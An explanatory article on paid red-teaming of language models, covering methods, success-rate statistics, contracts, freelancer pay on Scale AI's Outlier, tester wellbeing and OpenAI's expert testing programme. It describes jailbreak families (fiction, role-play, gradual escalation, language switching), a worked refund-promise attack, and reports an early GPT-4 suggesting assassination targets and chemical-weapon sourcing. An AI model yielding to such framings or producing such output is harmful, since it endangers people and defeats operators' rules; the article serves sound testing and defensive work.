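# Red-teaming contracts for language models

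## What a paid red-teaming engagement is

Red teaming is structured testing in which people or programs act as attackers to find a system's flaws. When the system is a large language model, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, testers mainly write adversarial prompts, which are inputs meant to make the model do what its developer or operator does not want. They read each response and try again. Model developers, government institutes, and companies that run chatbots on someone else's model pay for this work.

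The term "red teaming" comes from the military. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) trace its formal use to the 1960s, when the US armed forces had a "red team" act as the Soviet Union against a "blue team" that represented the United States. People in computer security later borrowed the term for staged break-ins. NIST, the US standards agency, officially defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* in its glossary as a "structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Feffer and colleagues compared six real exercises and about a hundred research papers, and found no agreement on who should do the testing or what they should test for. Because the term can cover very different jobs, a buyer has to specify the details in the statement of work, the part of a contract that sets out tasks, limits, deliverables and dates.

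### How it differs from testing software

A tester who gets a language model to misbehave can't count on the same attack working again, and often has to interpret the output to decide whether the attack succeeded. Both are easier when testing a shop's checkout page for security holes, because the same input usually opens the same hole and it is clear whether the tester reached the customer database.

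A model normally picks each next word partly by chance, so the same prompt can get a refusal on one try and a full answer on the next. To measure how often this happens, Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each under different randomness settings, and had another model sort every reply into refusal, partial answer or full answer. Depending on the model, 18 to 28% of the requests changed category at least once. With the randomness turned down to zero, 5 to 12% still did, probably because of tiny variations in the hardware's arithmetic and some inconsistency in the grading. These percentages may not apply to the big commercial systems, which are much larger. But repeated testing is useful for any model whose replies vary, and OWASP's *AI security testing*, guidance from a software security non-profit, recommends running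 a test several times and reporting a rate instead of a single pass or fail.

The other difficulty is deciding what counts as a failure. Unlike a program crash, a model's explanation of how to pick a lock is a failure only if the safety policy forbids it. This policy is the set of written rules on what a model must refuse or handle with care, and somebody has to judge each output against it.

A tester can wrongly count an answer as a successful attack when the policy does not forbid the request. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a published set of 160 supposedly forbidden requests based on the usage policies of large AI companies. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps, which those policies do not forbid on any reasonable reading. Of the ten requests about political activities, they considered one a clear breach of OpenAI's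 policy, seven borderline and two plainly allowed. Graders who work from the same instructions can also disagree. Larsen's two automated judges agreed on 89% of the replies that both labelled.

### Three targets, three kinds of proof

Most paid testing looks for ways to make a model break its safety policy. A jailbreak is an adversarial prompt or conversation that does this, and a universal jailbreak is one method that works across many forbidden requests. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker who may not be the user places instructions in content that the model reads during a task, such as a web page or an uploaded file. A model's safeguards are the defences around it, including trained refusals, filters on inputs and outputs, and account monitoring. To prove a policy violation, a tester needs a graded output, which consists of the model's text, the rule, and a grader's decision that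 the text breaks the rule.

Some testers try to extract training data instead. A model has memorised a passage from its training data if it retains the passage closely enough to reproduce it, and training-data extraction means prompting the model to output that text. Testers prove extraction by matching the output to a known text, under whatever measure of memorisation they have adopted. A plausible phone number is not enough, since the model may have made it up, and NIST (2025) warns that models can attach personal details to the wrong person. A match is less open to dispute than a policy violation. Feffer and colleagues class leaked training data among the risks that people agree are unacceptable, and hate speech among those whose definition people dispute.

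The remaining target is the hallucination, a false or invented statement that a model presents as fact. The tester has to check the statement and show a source that contradicts it, which can take far longer than provoking the error. Hallucinations also cause errors in the other kinds of testing. Chouldechova and colleagues point to earlier work in which automated judges scored hallucinated replies as successful jailbreaks.

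### From brief to retest

Suppose a shop wants to test the chatbot that answers its customers. The most important rule in the shop's policy is that the chatbot must never promise a refund, because only staff may grant one.

The work begins with a brief in which the shop names the system, the rules and the sort of attacker it worries about, such as an annoyed customer or a fraudster. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) divides an engagement into 15 steps and advises buyers to put the whole system in scope, including the databases and other software around the model. If the shop hires outsiders, the institute recommends that the contract cover confidential information, security measures and liability for anything that goes wrong, and forbid subcontracting. A vague brief can narrow the testing. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied,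 some testers with broad instructions and little time kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce.

Many buyers struggle to tell whether a firm can test how a real system behaves or only runs a packaged set of jailbreak prompts, according to Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* (2026). The second kind of service is common enough that OWASP gives it a name, "jailbreak-only" offerings, in its *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling*.

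How much of a model testers can see varies widely between jobs. For the shop, a login to the chatbot may be enough. The Japan AI Safety Institute cautions that attacks on the live chatbot could slow the service for real customers. Testing a copy instead may give different results, so OWASP recommends giving the copy the same model version, instructions, permissions and filters as the live chatbot.

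Testers often start the attack with automated tools that run through known techniques. The institute warns that these tools report many false successes, so a person has to check the results. Testers then write prompts by hand, which takes skill. An attack can span several messages, and OWASP notes that a rule that holds in a chatbot's first reply may fail by the tenth. Practice lags behind on this point. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes interviews with 22 people who build or reuse collections of adversarial prompts, 19 of whom concentrated on single messages.

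The testers keep records throughout. The institute suggests routing manual attacks through a program that logs every prompt, and taking a screenshot whenever an attack works. Each output is then graded on whether it broke a rule and how much harm it could do. Severity depends on the business. In OWASP's example, a user talks a car dealership's chatbot into quoting a price, and the severity depends largely on whether the quote would legally bind the dealer.

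The main product of all this is the finding, a documented failure with the prompt, the output, the rule broken and a severity rating. The institute also wants the report to record the tester's intent, the reason for calling the attack a success, whether the operator noticed, and possible remedies. An invented finding for the shop could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule broken | The chatbot must never promise a refund. It refers all refund requests to staff. |
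| Conditions | Test copy with the live site's instructions and filters; new conversation; no customer account |
| Intent | To obtain a written promise that a customer could later hold against the shop |
| Prompt | After two ordinary questions about delivery, the tester mentions that a manager has already agreed to a refund and asks for written confirmation. |
| Output | "We have approved your refund of £40. It will reach you within five days." |
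| Reason for the grade | The output is an unconditional promise, and no member of staff had approved a refund. |
| Reproduction | 7 of 20 new conversations |
| Detection | No alert reached the shop's staff. |
| Severity | High: the attack takes no technical skill, and the shop may have to pay. |
| Suggested remedy | Block any reply that confirms a refund unless the order system holds an approval. |

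The testers draft the report and the shop's managers check it for factual errors, although the testers should report a serious and urgent flaw to them at once. After the shop makes its repairs, the testers replay the recorded attacks. They need the reproduction figure to interpret the results. An attack that works in 7 of 20 conversations has a 65% chance of failing on a single retry even if nobody has fixed anything. If the flaw remained, twenty retries in a row would all fail in only about one of every 5,500 retests.

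### The attack success rate

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce a violation under a stated grading rule. Say the shop's testers write ten refund requests, each on different grounds, and send each one 20 times. Of the 200 replies, 12 promise a refund. Seven of those answer one request, three answer another, and two more requests account for one each.

The success rate is 6% per attempt (12 of 200) and 40% per request (4 of 10), where a request counts as a success if any of its 20 attempts worked. The per-attempt rate estimates how often a customer would succeed by asking once, while the per-request rate is closer to what a persistent customer could achieve. Both are correct, but a reader who doesn't know which one is being reported could badly misread the result.

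The chance of at least one success rises quickly with the number of tries. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, that chance over k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 1%, 392 tries give at least one success 98% of the time.

Chouldechova and colleagues took the number 392 from a published comparison of two attack methods. One had scored 89% and the other 31% against the same model, but the 89% came from picking the best of 392 replies to each request and the 31% from a single reply. The researchers then ran their own test, sending each of the 160 requests mentioned above 50 times to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older Meta model, at a high randomness setting. The requests were in plain wording, with no jailbreak. At least one try succeeded for 83% of them. Repeated tries alone therefore came close to the 88% that the best of 17 purpose-built jailbreak methods had scored against that model,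 under a slightly different judge.

Grading errors also distort the measured violation rate. It equals the true rate times the share of real violations that the judge catches, plus the rate of harmless replies times the share that the judge wrongly flags. Suppose two models both break the policy on half of all attempts. If the judge catches 90% of the first model's violations and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless replies, the measured rate is 60%. If it catches 76% of the second model's violations and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless replies, the measured rate is 46%. The second model looks considerably safer, although the judge is right 80% of the time in both cases.

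Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a buyer can conclude from a report with no findings. Suppose a chatbot breaks a rule either once in 100 attempts or once in 200, and the buyer thinks the two rates equally likely. After 520 attempts without a violation, the probability of the worse rate drops from 50% to about 7%, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. If violations are ten times rarer, once in 1,000 attempts or once in 2,000, the same clean result lowers the probability only to about 44%, so the buyer has learned very little. A reproduced failure shows that the model can produce the forbidden output, a possibility that 520 clean attempts cannot rule out. NIST adds that tests may understate what attackers with more time, resources or luck could find.

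### Four ways of paying

Prices are hard to find. Feffer and colleagues found hourly rates for crowdworkers, who do small online tasks, but none of their six cases included a full account of the costs.

Under hourly pay, the buyer pays testers for their time, whether or not they find flaws. Under project pay, the buyer agrees a price for the work and deliverables in the statement of work. Under payment by result, the buyer pays only testers whose findings qualify, often through a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders for flaws that meet published criteria. In a contest, the organiser pays by rank, so a tester's income depends on how well the others do.

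Bounties and contests may attract people who have no contract with the developer and whose attacks would ordinarily break its terms of use. These people have reason to look for a safe harbour, which is the developer's promise not to take legal or account action against testers who follow set rules.

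## Freelancers paid by the hour on Scale AI's Outlier

Outlier is an online platform, owned by the American data company Scale AI, where freelancers do paid tasks that AI developers use to train and test their models. More than 900,000 freelancers work on it for clients such as Meta, OpenAI and Google, according to a Reuters story summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026). Meta also owns 49% of Scale. Red teaming is only some of the work, and Scale AI describes tasks involving harmful prompts as a "relatively small but important part" of what the freelancers contribute.

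### The leaked documents

Documents about these tasks leaked to the press in April 2025. Business Insider's *Docs show how freelancers test AI by creating 'harmful' prompts* (2025) describes freelancers whose job was to write prompts that might draw a harmful answer from a model. They worked within risk categories, on subjects such as suicide, abuse and terrorism, and were told to be creative.

They also had instructions to avoid child sexual abuse material. Getting a model to produce it may be a crime even for a tester, so a client has to check the model's safeguards against it another way.

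Rojas's investigation for the news agency AFP, *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain*, found Outlier listings offering $30 to $50 an hour to experts in biology, Malay or computer coding in Spanish.

Accounts differ on how freely freelancers can refuse tasks. Business Insider reported that they could not opt out of a risk category once assigned to it. Scale AI says that participation is always optional, that freelancers get advance notice of sensitive content, and that they can leave a project at any time without losing access to later work. It also quotes a freelancer who says workers can skip any task that makes them uncomfortable.

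Both accounts could be true. A freelancer might be happy to write prompts about fraud but not about suicide. If the project covers both, the freelancer might have to skip the suicide tasks one by one, or leave and give up the remaining hours. Scale does not say whether it pays for time spent on an abandoned task. Freelancers who depend on the income may value the right to leave less than the right to choose a category.

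Workers have also complained about the warnings. A student who transcribed audio for Outlier told The Guardian (*Porn, dog poo and social media snaps*) that the instructions had ruled out nudity and gore, but that a pornographic recording turned up anyway. A source told the newspaper that Scale shuts down tasks when someone flags inappropriate content, and that it does not take on projects involving pornography. In the United States, workers have sued Scale, alleging that it exposed them to traumatic content without adequate safeguards. They said they had to talk with a chatbot about subjects such as suicide, poisoning and murder. Scale declined to discuss the lawsuits with Rojas, but said that workers always get a warning about such topics and can stop a task at any time.

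### From a rule to an adversarial prompt

A freelancer who receives a risk category still has to turn it into a prompt. The shop's refund policy is a harmless example of how this works.

The tester starts by choosing one rule, in this case the ban on promising refunds. The tester then looks for the edge of the rule, where reasonable people could disagree about whether a reply breaks it. Some possible replies are:

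| Chatbot's reply | Does it break the rule? |
|---|---|
| "Only our staff can approve refunds. I have passed on your request." | No |
| "Customers whose parcels arrive late usually get their money back." | Unclear. It is a prediction, but a customer could take it for a promise. |
| "If the kettle is faulty, we will refund you in full." | Probably. It is a promise with a condition attached. |
| "You will have your money back by Friday." | Yes |

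The shop worries most about an outright promise from the chatbot, but its developer has probably tested for that already. A prediction or a conditional promise may be easier to get because it sounds like ordinary helpfulness. Before the attack begins, the tester should ask the shop how to grade these replies, because otherwise the success rate will depend on who grades them.

Then the tester needs a framing, a setting that makes the forbidden reply seem natural. The tester could pose as a new employee who wants to see a sample answer to a complaint, or ask for a translation of a letter about a refund. Some framings produce worthless results. If the chatbot writes a story in which a shopkeeper gives a refund, it hasn't promised the customer anything. The tester has to bring the conversation back to the real order and get a reply that a customer could hold the shop to.

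One framing may fail where another works, so the tester varies the prompt. Changing everything at once would reveal a failure but not its cause, so the tester uses a grid to keep track of the changes. Five grounds for a refund (a late parcel, a faulty kettle, the wrong size, an unwanted gift and a double charge) and four framings make 20 prompts. The tester sends each one in 20 new conversations, for a total of 400. If the chatbot promises refunds only for double charges, and only when the customer writes in Polish, the shop knows what to repair.

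The tester can also escalate over several turns, asking for only a little more each time. The tester might start with a question the chatbot should answer, such as how long a refund takes after staff approve it. The next questions could be which reasons staff usually accept, whether a late parcel is one of them, and finally whether the money is on its way.

The tester saves every conversation in full, whether or not the chatbot broke the rule, because both kinds are needed to calculate the success rate. The grader judges only the chatbot's replies, however outrageous the tester's messages are.

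### Families of technique

Many of the framings in use today originated with hobbyists. For *Summon a demon and bind it*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2025) interviewed 28 people who attacked language models. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Some interviewees did it professionally, but most did it in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun, and their jobs ranged from university professor to inventory manager at a cannabis farm. The researchers sorted the interviewees' methods into 12 strategies and 35 techniques.

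Fiction was among the most popular methods. The attacker asks for the forbidden material in a story or poem, or describes an imaginary world where the usual rules don't apply. In role-play, the attacker claims to be someone with authority, or asks the model to play a character with fewer scruples. Both methods give the model a reason to treat a forbidden request as acceptable.

The last stage of the refund conversation uses gradual escalation. Inie and colleagues note that later research calls this the "foot-in-the-door" technique, after the sales trick of getting a small favour before asking for a large one. Attackers may also change the language or format of a request, for example by putting it into a foreign language, computer code or a table, hoping that the safeguards work less well there than in a plain English conversation.

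The interviewees saw developers block methods from one week to the next, and by the time the study appeared, many of the techniques no longer worked on the most popular models. The families of techniques are more durable than particular prompts, and a tester can still use them as a checklist for coverage. One interviewee predicted that attacks that exploit real doubt about what is appropriate would keep working longer than those that simply order the model to ignore its instructions. If so, testers have a practical reason to spend time on borderline cases.

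None of this requires programming. Inie and colleagues cite an experiment with 92 people in which participants without specialist training jailbroke models, although those who rated their own knowledge higher tended to succeed more often. Most of the hobbyists had no system for storing their prompts and the model's answers, and many thought they should have one. Records matter more in paid work, because a client can't fix a flaw that nobody can reproduce. When the researchers asked about motives, one interviewee answered, "I want somebody to hire me to do this."

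### Hourly rates in 2026

By 2026 several companies were advertising for red-teamers paid by the hour. Mercor, which supplies experts to AI laboratories, offered $70 to $84 an hour for an *AI Safety Red Teamer*. Alignerr, which also recruits freelancers for laboratories, offered $15 to $75 for people with security knowledge and $40 to $120 for an *AI Red Team Tester*, a role that required no security background. A listing on an effective altruism website, *AI Red Teamer, Frontier AI Safety*, sought creative writers and technologists at $30 to $50. The website warned that AI had generated the listing's text.

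| Advertisement | Month in 2026 | Hourly rate | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignerr, red team tester | May | $40–$120 | Creative and adversarial thinking, clear writing, attention to detail |
| *AI Red Teamer, Frontier AI Safety* | May | $30–$50 | Creative writing or technology; designing attacks that run over several steps |
| Alignerr, security testing | June | $15–$75 | Cybersecurity, hands-on experience with AI, written reports |
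| Mercor | July | $70–$84 | A degree, at least five years in a relevant profession, experience of adversarial prompts or of evaluating advanced models |

Pay does not rise consistently with the qualifications required. Alignerr set a lower minimum and maximum rate for the job that called for security knowledge than for the one that did not. Its ranges are so wide that an applicant could hardly guess the actual pay. Mercor asked for the most experience and gave the narrowest range. It listed investigative journalism and the life sciences as relevant professions alongside AI safety, which suggests that clients want subject knowledge as well as skill with prompts.

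All four advertised jobs involved some form of documentation. For the tester job, Alignerr asked for "clear reproduction steps" and a severity rating for each problem, two of the main parts of a finding.

A high hourly rate doesn't guarantee a high income. The listing at $30 to $50 an hour was for four to six weeks, at 10 to 40 hours a week, so a tester could earn from $1,200 to $12,000 before needing another contract. Mercor engages its testers as independent contractors and may shorten a project or end it early. Some other work in the industry pays less. Anthropic told Rojas that it requires its subcontractors to pay data labellers at least $16 an hour, a dollar above the bottom of Alignerr's range.

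These rates are what workers are paid. The client's price also has to cover recruiting and screening people, managing the project, running the software, checking the results and the platform's profit. The advertisements don't include that price, so a buyer can use them to estimate only the wages in a quotation.

### As many hours grading as attacking

A buyer also needs to know how many hours to pay for. Scale does not say in its statement how long its freelancers take or how often their attacks work, but Google DeepMind has published figures from a similar exercise. For *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), 225 people attacked an unnamed company model in January 2024. Their 8,360 conversations took 1,614 hours, and grading them took another 1,622 hours.

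That is nearly 12 minutes of attacking and 12 minutes of grading per conversation. At the same pace, the shop's 400 conversations would take about 155 hours, or $7,750 in wages at $50 an hour. Refund conversations would probably go faster because they would be shorter than the STAR conversations, which averaged 16 turns. But budgeting only for the attacks would still cover only about half of the work.

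Weidinger and colleagues paid testers for their time, at or above the local living wage, so that they had no reason to rush. A computer program generated the instructions by filling in a template with a rule from the safety policy, a purpose for the conversation (such as finding information), and a low, medium or high level of aggression. At the high level, testers could "beg, threaten, persuade, trick" or try to coerce the chatbot. For the rules on hate speech and stereotypes, the program also named a group of people for the chatbot to target. The testers chose their own topics.

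The random combinations were meant to stop testers from returning to whatever was easiest to break, a problem that Feffer and colleagues had found in exercises with broad instructions. The researchers compared a sample of their conversations with samples from two exercises with more open instructions, one at Anthropic and one at the hacker conference DEF CON. The STAR conversations concentrated on the intended subjects and were no more clustered than the others. The three exercises also differed in their models and participants, so the comparison can't show how much the template contributed.

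Two people graded every conversation on a four-point scale, from "definitely broke the rule" to "definitely didn't", and wrote down their reasons. If their grades were two or more points apart, a third person read the conversation and both explanations before giving another grade. Even so, agreement was moderate, at 0.50 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The graders disagreed, for example, about whether a story containing stereotypes promotes them, and whether a disclaimer excuses what follows it. Some thought that a model which misbehaved only after heavy provocation had not really broken the rule.

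The graders' backgrounds affected the results too. When a conversation targeted a particular group, graders from that group found a breach of the hate speech rule in 50% of cases, compared with 41% for other graders. Attackers from the targeted group got the model to break the assigned rule in 26% of conversations, compared with 29% for other attackers, a gap small enough to be due to chance. For this sort of testing, a client that can match only some of its workers to the subject would probably do better to start with the graders.

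### Pressure on the testers

Even a contract that pays for enough hours can leave testers unable to look for the most serious problems. For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it, including company employees, staff of outside testing firms, and university researchers.

Some testers had very little freedom. One outside expert helped test a government chatbot by writing prompts to see whether it would repeat terms from a list of four to five thousand sensitive ones. Checking for listed terms makes grading easy, but it can miss dangerous advice that uses none of them. A tester at a social media company similarly said that the team's discussions never went beyond the keywords its managers had assigned.

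Other testers got into trouble for finding too much. Eleven interviewees said that red teaming began only after the software had been built, when repairs were expensive and could delay the launch. An employee of an outside firm recalled that by the fifth day of one test, the boss was hinting that the testers should let the defenders win. In another case, testers got into the systems behind a weather forecasting product and paused its sensors. The managers were furious and ordered them to stop. An engineer at an online retailer said that the company was content to be the second worst in the industry on AI safety, because regulators would then leave it alone.

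The work often went to people with little power to object. On one government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers on the defending side. Another team consisted of four part-time interns. The study shows how an employer can weaken a test without changing the contract, but it can't show how common these problems are, because the interviewees came through social media and personal contacts and more than half had less than a year's experience.

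Freelancers on a platform may be further from this sort of office politics, because they don't have to sit beside the engineers whose product they have just broken. But their incentives are still weak, because an hourly worker earns nothing extra for a serious finding and can lose future hours if the project ends.

### Psychological harm and remedies

To test a model on hate speech or self-harm, someone has to imagine what a cruel or desperate person would write, write it, and read the answer. In *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025), Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues argue that this can be harder on people than content moderation, which involves reviewing what others have posted, because the tester helps create the material. They are particularly concerned about moral injury, the guilt and shame people can feel after acting against their own moral beliefs. In an earlier interview study that they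 cite, red-teamers described nightmares, intrusive thoughts and symptoms of post-traumatic stress, and felt worse about themselves the better they were at the job.

Testers may experience stress even when they know the target is a machine. Pendse and colleagues cite a virtual reality experiment in which people showed physical signs of stress when they gave electric shocks to a character they knew was not real. The signs were weaker but still measurable when the character communicated only by text, the condition closest to a chatbot. The experiment measured stress at the time but not lasting harm.

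Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, found little research on the psychological effects of red teaming and relied largely on what is known about content moderators. Participants in an early exercise at Anthropic felt positive about their tasks. Red teaming probably harms some people, but nobody yet knows how many, or whether doing it for one hour a week is much safer than doing it for forty.

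One of the two women whom Ren and colleagues interviewed said that her managers had gradually moved the testing of AI-generated pornography from men to women. Men had complained or left, and the managers considered women more "stable". This is one person's account of one company. More interviewees described a lack of support. Most of their employers offered no formal psychological help, and one tester said that people had to look after their own mental health.

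Pendse and colleagues suggest borrowing remedies from other professions. Actors use routines to step out of a role and talk afterwards about how it felt. Red-teamers could similarly use a separate username and chat program for attacks, and meet regularly with other testers. Confidentiality agreements usually cover the flaws that testers discover, but may leave testers free to discuss their feelings, even with people at other companies. Managers could vary the assignments, as some social work departments do, so that nobody spends every day on the same kind of abuse. Red-teamers could also borrow an idea from war photographers and treat disturbing material like radiation, tracking their exposure and learning their own warning signs, such as drinking more or sleeping badly. These ideas are sensible, but the researchers did not test them on red-teamers.

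Scale AI offers weekly wellness sessions and support programmes, and told Rojas that it also has an anonymous hotline. The freelancer quoted in its statement had "never felt the need to use them", which is little evidence of whether the services work. Gillespie and colleagues criticise the organisers of a public red-teaming event for calling it safe because nobody had visited the therapists on call. People may stay away because of stigma or fear for their jobs. Freelancers can also lose paid time by attending, unless the platform pays for it. The researchers consider support from others in the same job one of the most effective protections, but someone who works alone at home may find it hard to get.

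They also warn that monitoring workers' wellbeing can turn into surveillance. Outlier already faces surveillance complaints, though for different reasons. On October 27, 2026, the privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. It alleges that up to 19 trackers follow freelancers as they work, and that the platform records their keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. According to Bot Mutiny, researchers in Paris found that they could turn the records into a video of a whole work session. Freelancers must also send identity documents and a video of their face to an outside company.

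The complaints concern Outlier's freelancers in general. If the tracking extends to red teaming, a freelancer's file could contain hours of threats and abuse written in character, along with proof of who wrote them. Weidinger and colleagues had promised their testers that nobody would attribute the conversations to them. Scale rejected noyb's allegations the next day. Popular AI reported in *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (2026) that the company maintains it discloses its practices and that freelancers agree to them. By early November, no regulator had found that Scale broke the law.

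## Experts under non-disclosure agreements at OpenAI

OpenAI also pays outside testers for their time, but it recruits many of them for their knowledge of subjects such as chemistry, law or disinformation. They usually sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids them from revealing certain things they learn. OpenAI has recruited outside experts since early 2022, when it asked some to test its image generator, DALL-E 2.

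### From GPT-4 to the Red Teaming Network

Later in 2022, OpenAI hired 50 academics and other experts to attack its unreleased language model, GPT-4, over six months. Murgia (2023) interviewed more than a dozen of the testers for *OpenAI’s red team*, published in the Financial Times. They included professors, teachers, lawyers and risk analysts, mostly from the United States and Europe. Each spent 10 to 40 hours on the work, and most of those interviewed earned about $100 an hour. Only one of the freelance advertisements from 2026 listed a higher maximum rate.

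A tester at that rate would have made $1,000 to $4,000. If all 50 had earned that much, OpenAI would have paid them a total of $50,000 to $200,000. The real figure may be lower, because some of OpenAI's testers decline payment, according to Sherwood News' *The crash test dummies for new AI models*. The estimate leaves out pay for the staff who ran the tests and repaired the model.

Most of the testers worked on problems from their own fields. Andrew White, a chemical engineering professor, got GPT-4 to suggest a compound that could serve as a chemical weapon. With access to scientific papers and a directory of manufacturers, the model also found somewhere to have it made. Lauren Kahn, who studies military uses of AI, got more detailed advice on a cyberattack than she had expected, although she and other security testers saw the answers become considerably safer during testing. Paul Röttger,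 a PhD student who worked on online hate speech, asked for content such as extremist recruitment messages. The news site Sifted reported that he told OpenAI when the model complied, and tried again after the company had worked on the problem.

In 2023 OpenAI set up the Red Teaming Network, a standing pool of experts, so that it would not have to recruit from scratch before each major release. OpenAI promised to pay members for their time on red-teaming projects but did not publish a rate. A member might work as little as five to ten hours in a year. At the GPT-4 testers' rate of $100 an hour, five hours would bring in $500. The company would choose people for each project by their expertise, so members could not expect to test every model.

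An NDA covered all of the network's projects, and some could stay confidential indefinitely. Members could still publish their own research and take other work. Applications closed on December 1, 2023, though OpenAI said it might reopen them. In an update for the 2025 AI summit in Paris, OpenAI (2025) still described the network as part of its external testing and said the network's members included research institutions and civil society groups.

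### Why experience with AI was optional

The 2023 call listed 26 fields, including anthropology, child safety, healthcare and linguistics. Applicants did not need technical ability or experience with AI. OpenAI said it most valued people's willingness to take part and the perspective they would bring to judging a system's effects.

Recruiting subject experts makes sense because testers usually write their attacks in ordinary language, and a chemist can learn the basics fairly quickly. Someone who knows chatbots but not chemistry would struggle to tell whether an alarming answer was nonsense, school textbook material, or the one step a would-be poisoner was missing, and the severity rating depends on which it is.

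Testers who speak other languages can also find flaws that an English-speaking team would miss. Roya Pakzad, a human rights researcher, tested GPT-4 in English and Farsi and found more made-up names, numbers and events in the Farsi answers, according to Murgia. OpenAI later made fluency in more than one language a criterion for the network.

The company has similar priorities when it hires staff. In its job advertisement for a *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist*, OpenAI looks for at least eight years of technical experience with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, but lists AI safety testing experience only as "nice to have". The specialist leads biology red teaming, decides which ambiguous findings matter most in the real world, and manages a bounty programme. The salary is $158,400 to $320,000, or roughly $76 to $154 an hour for a 40-hour week, plus equity.

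Even experts may find severity harder to judge as models improve. In OpenAI's white paper, *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2024), Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues warn that testers will need more and more knowledge to assess the risk of an answer. Scores on a virology test from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, suggest that this has already happened in one field. Human experts scored 22.6% on questions matched to their specialities, and GPT-5 scored 41.4% in 2025. GPT-6 Astra scored 57.8% on the questions it did not refuse, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report OpenAI published with the model. Experts who get most of the questions wrong could easily overlook a dangerous answer that is correct, although answering exam questions is different from assessing a plot.

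### Planning a campaign

OpenAI calls a test of a particular model or issue a "campaign". Ahmad and colleagues explain that planning a campaign starts with a threat model, a description of what could go wrong, who might cause it and whom it would hurt. The company's staff set the first priorities because they have seen the early test results and know what new abilities to expect. They also consider past problems and likely uses of the model. Outside testers can then narrow these priorities or add to them.

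Staff give testers questions for each area of testing. For cybersecurity, they ask whether the model makes an attack faster, cheaper or more accurate, or lets someone with less expertise carry it out. For medicine and law, they ask whether it has become overconfident or invents more citations. These questions give testers a standard of comparison, since an answer about a dangerous subject may not make anything easier for an attacker.

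The threat model also determines which experts to recruit. For GPT-4, OpenAI gave priority to natural science, cybersecurity, and the risk that the model might act on its own or seek power. Misleading pictures and biased portrayals of people mattered more for DALL-E 3, an image generator. Similarly, a shop that fears refund fraud might hire a former fraud investigator to test its chatbot.

A single campaign can cover very different risks. According to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), testers of the o1 models tried jailbreaks, asked for help planning real-world attacks, and examined the models' use in natural science and ability to do AI research.

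### Four levels of access

The staff then have to decide which version of the model the testers will see. Ahmad and colleagues describe four levels of access:

| Version | What testers can learn | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased model without safeguards | Early signs of new abilities, in time to influence the first rounds of safety training | It is harder to use, may not show its full abilities, and says little about the safety of the finished product. It can also take extra engineering to provide. |
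| Unreleased model with some safeguards | Whether trained refusals work, and what abilities the later stages of training have added | Its safety still differs from that of the finished product. |
| Unreleased model with safeguards in the model and the surrounding system | Whether outer defences such as filters work as well | It may lack account enforcement and the monitoring that detects and responds to abuse. |
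| Released product | How the complete system behaves, including connected tools and enforcement | Users already have access, so they may run into a flaw before the testers do. |

A tester can learn different things about the shop's chatbot at each stage. Before the model is taught the refund rule, a tester who gets it to promise a refund learns nothing about the safeguards, but might discover that it writes convincing fake receipts, which the shop had not thought to forbid. Once the model has been trained to refuse, the tester can try to talk it out of the rule. If the shop adds a filter, the tester can look for promises that the filter misses, such as one in Polish. The tester needs the live site to find out whether anyone notices the fiftieth attempt from the same account.

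Nathan Labenz, an entrepreneur who tested an early, unprotected version of GPT-4, pretended to be a radical who wanted to slow down AI. The model suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named them. Labenz told Sherwood News that this version "didn't have seat belts". OpenAI could learn from the answer what its safeguards had to prevent, but such results are easy to misread as evidence of how the released model would respond.

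Testers who receive two versions of a model can assess its abilities separately from its safeguards. For GPT-5, SecureBio tested both the protected model and a "helpful-only" version, which OpenAI had trained to answer any request, however harmful. OpenAI reported that the protected model refused every prompt in SecureBio's longer biology tests. With that version alone, SecureBio could not have measured the model's abilities on those tests. The helpful-only version showed abilities broadly similar to those of o3, an earlier model. The refusals suggested that the safeguards worked, though they did not rule out a jailbreak that SecureBio hadn't tried.

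Some testers see several versions of a model in one campaign. One GPT-4o tester told Sherwood News they tested five or six versions over three months. In the last phase, testers used the model as a customer would, through the voice feature in the iPhone app. Frequent changes let OpenAI check its fixes, but they also make findings go out of date, sometimes before the campaign ends.

### Instructions, interfaces and records

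Testers receive instructions that may describe the model, its known weaknesses and its existing safeguards. When OpenAI wants to discover new risks, it often leaves testers free to explore. A more structured test may specify the topics to cover, the threat model and the format of the results.

With API access, testers can use software to send thousands of prompts automatically. The ordinary ChatGPT page is better for finding out what happens to a typical user. OpenAI also has feedback pages that can show several answers to the same prompt side by side, which helps testers notice when a model refuses once and complies the next time.

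Ahmad and colleagues want each finding to include the type of risk and notes on how the tester chose the severity rating, in addition to the usual prompt, output and rating. The notes are particularly useful when the tester is a specialist and the reader is not, since an engineer can't make much of a chemist's "high" rating without the reason. The paper's list of common elements omits how often the attack worked, but OpenAI can rerun the saved prompt to find out.

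### How instructions change the results

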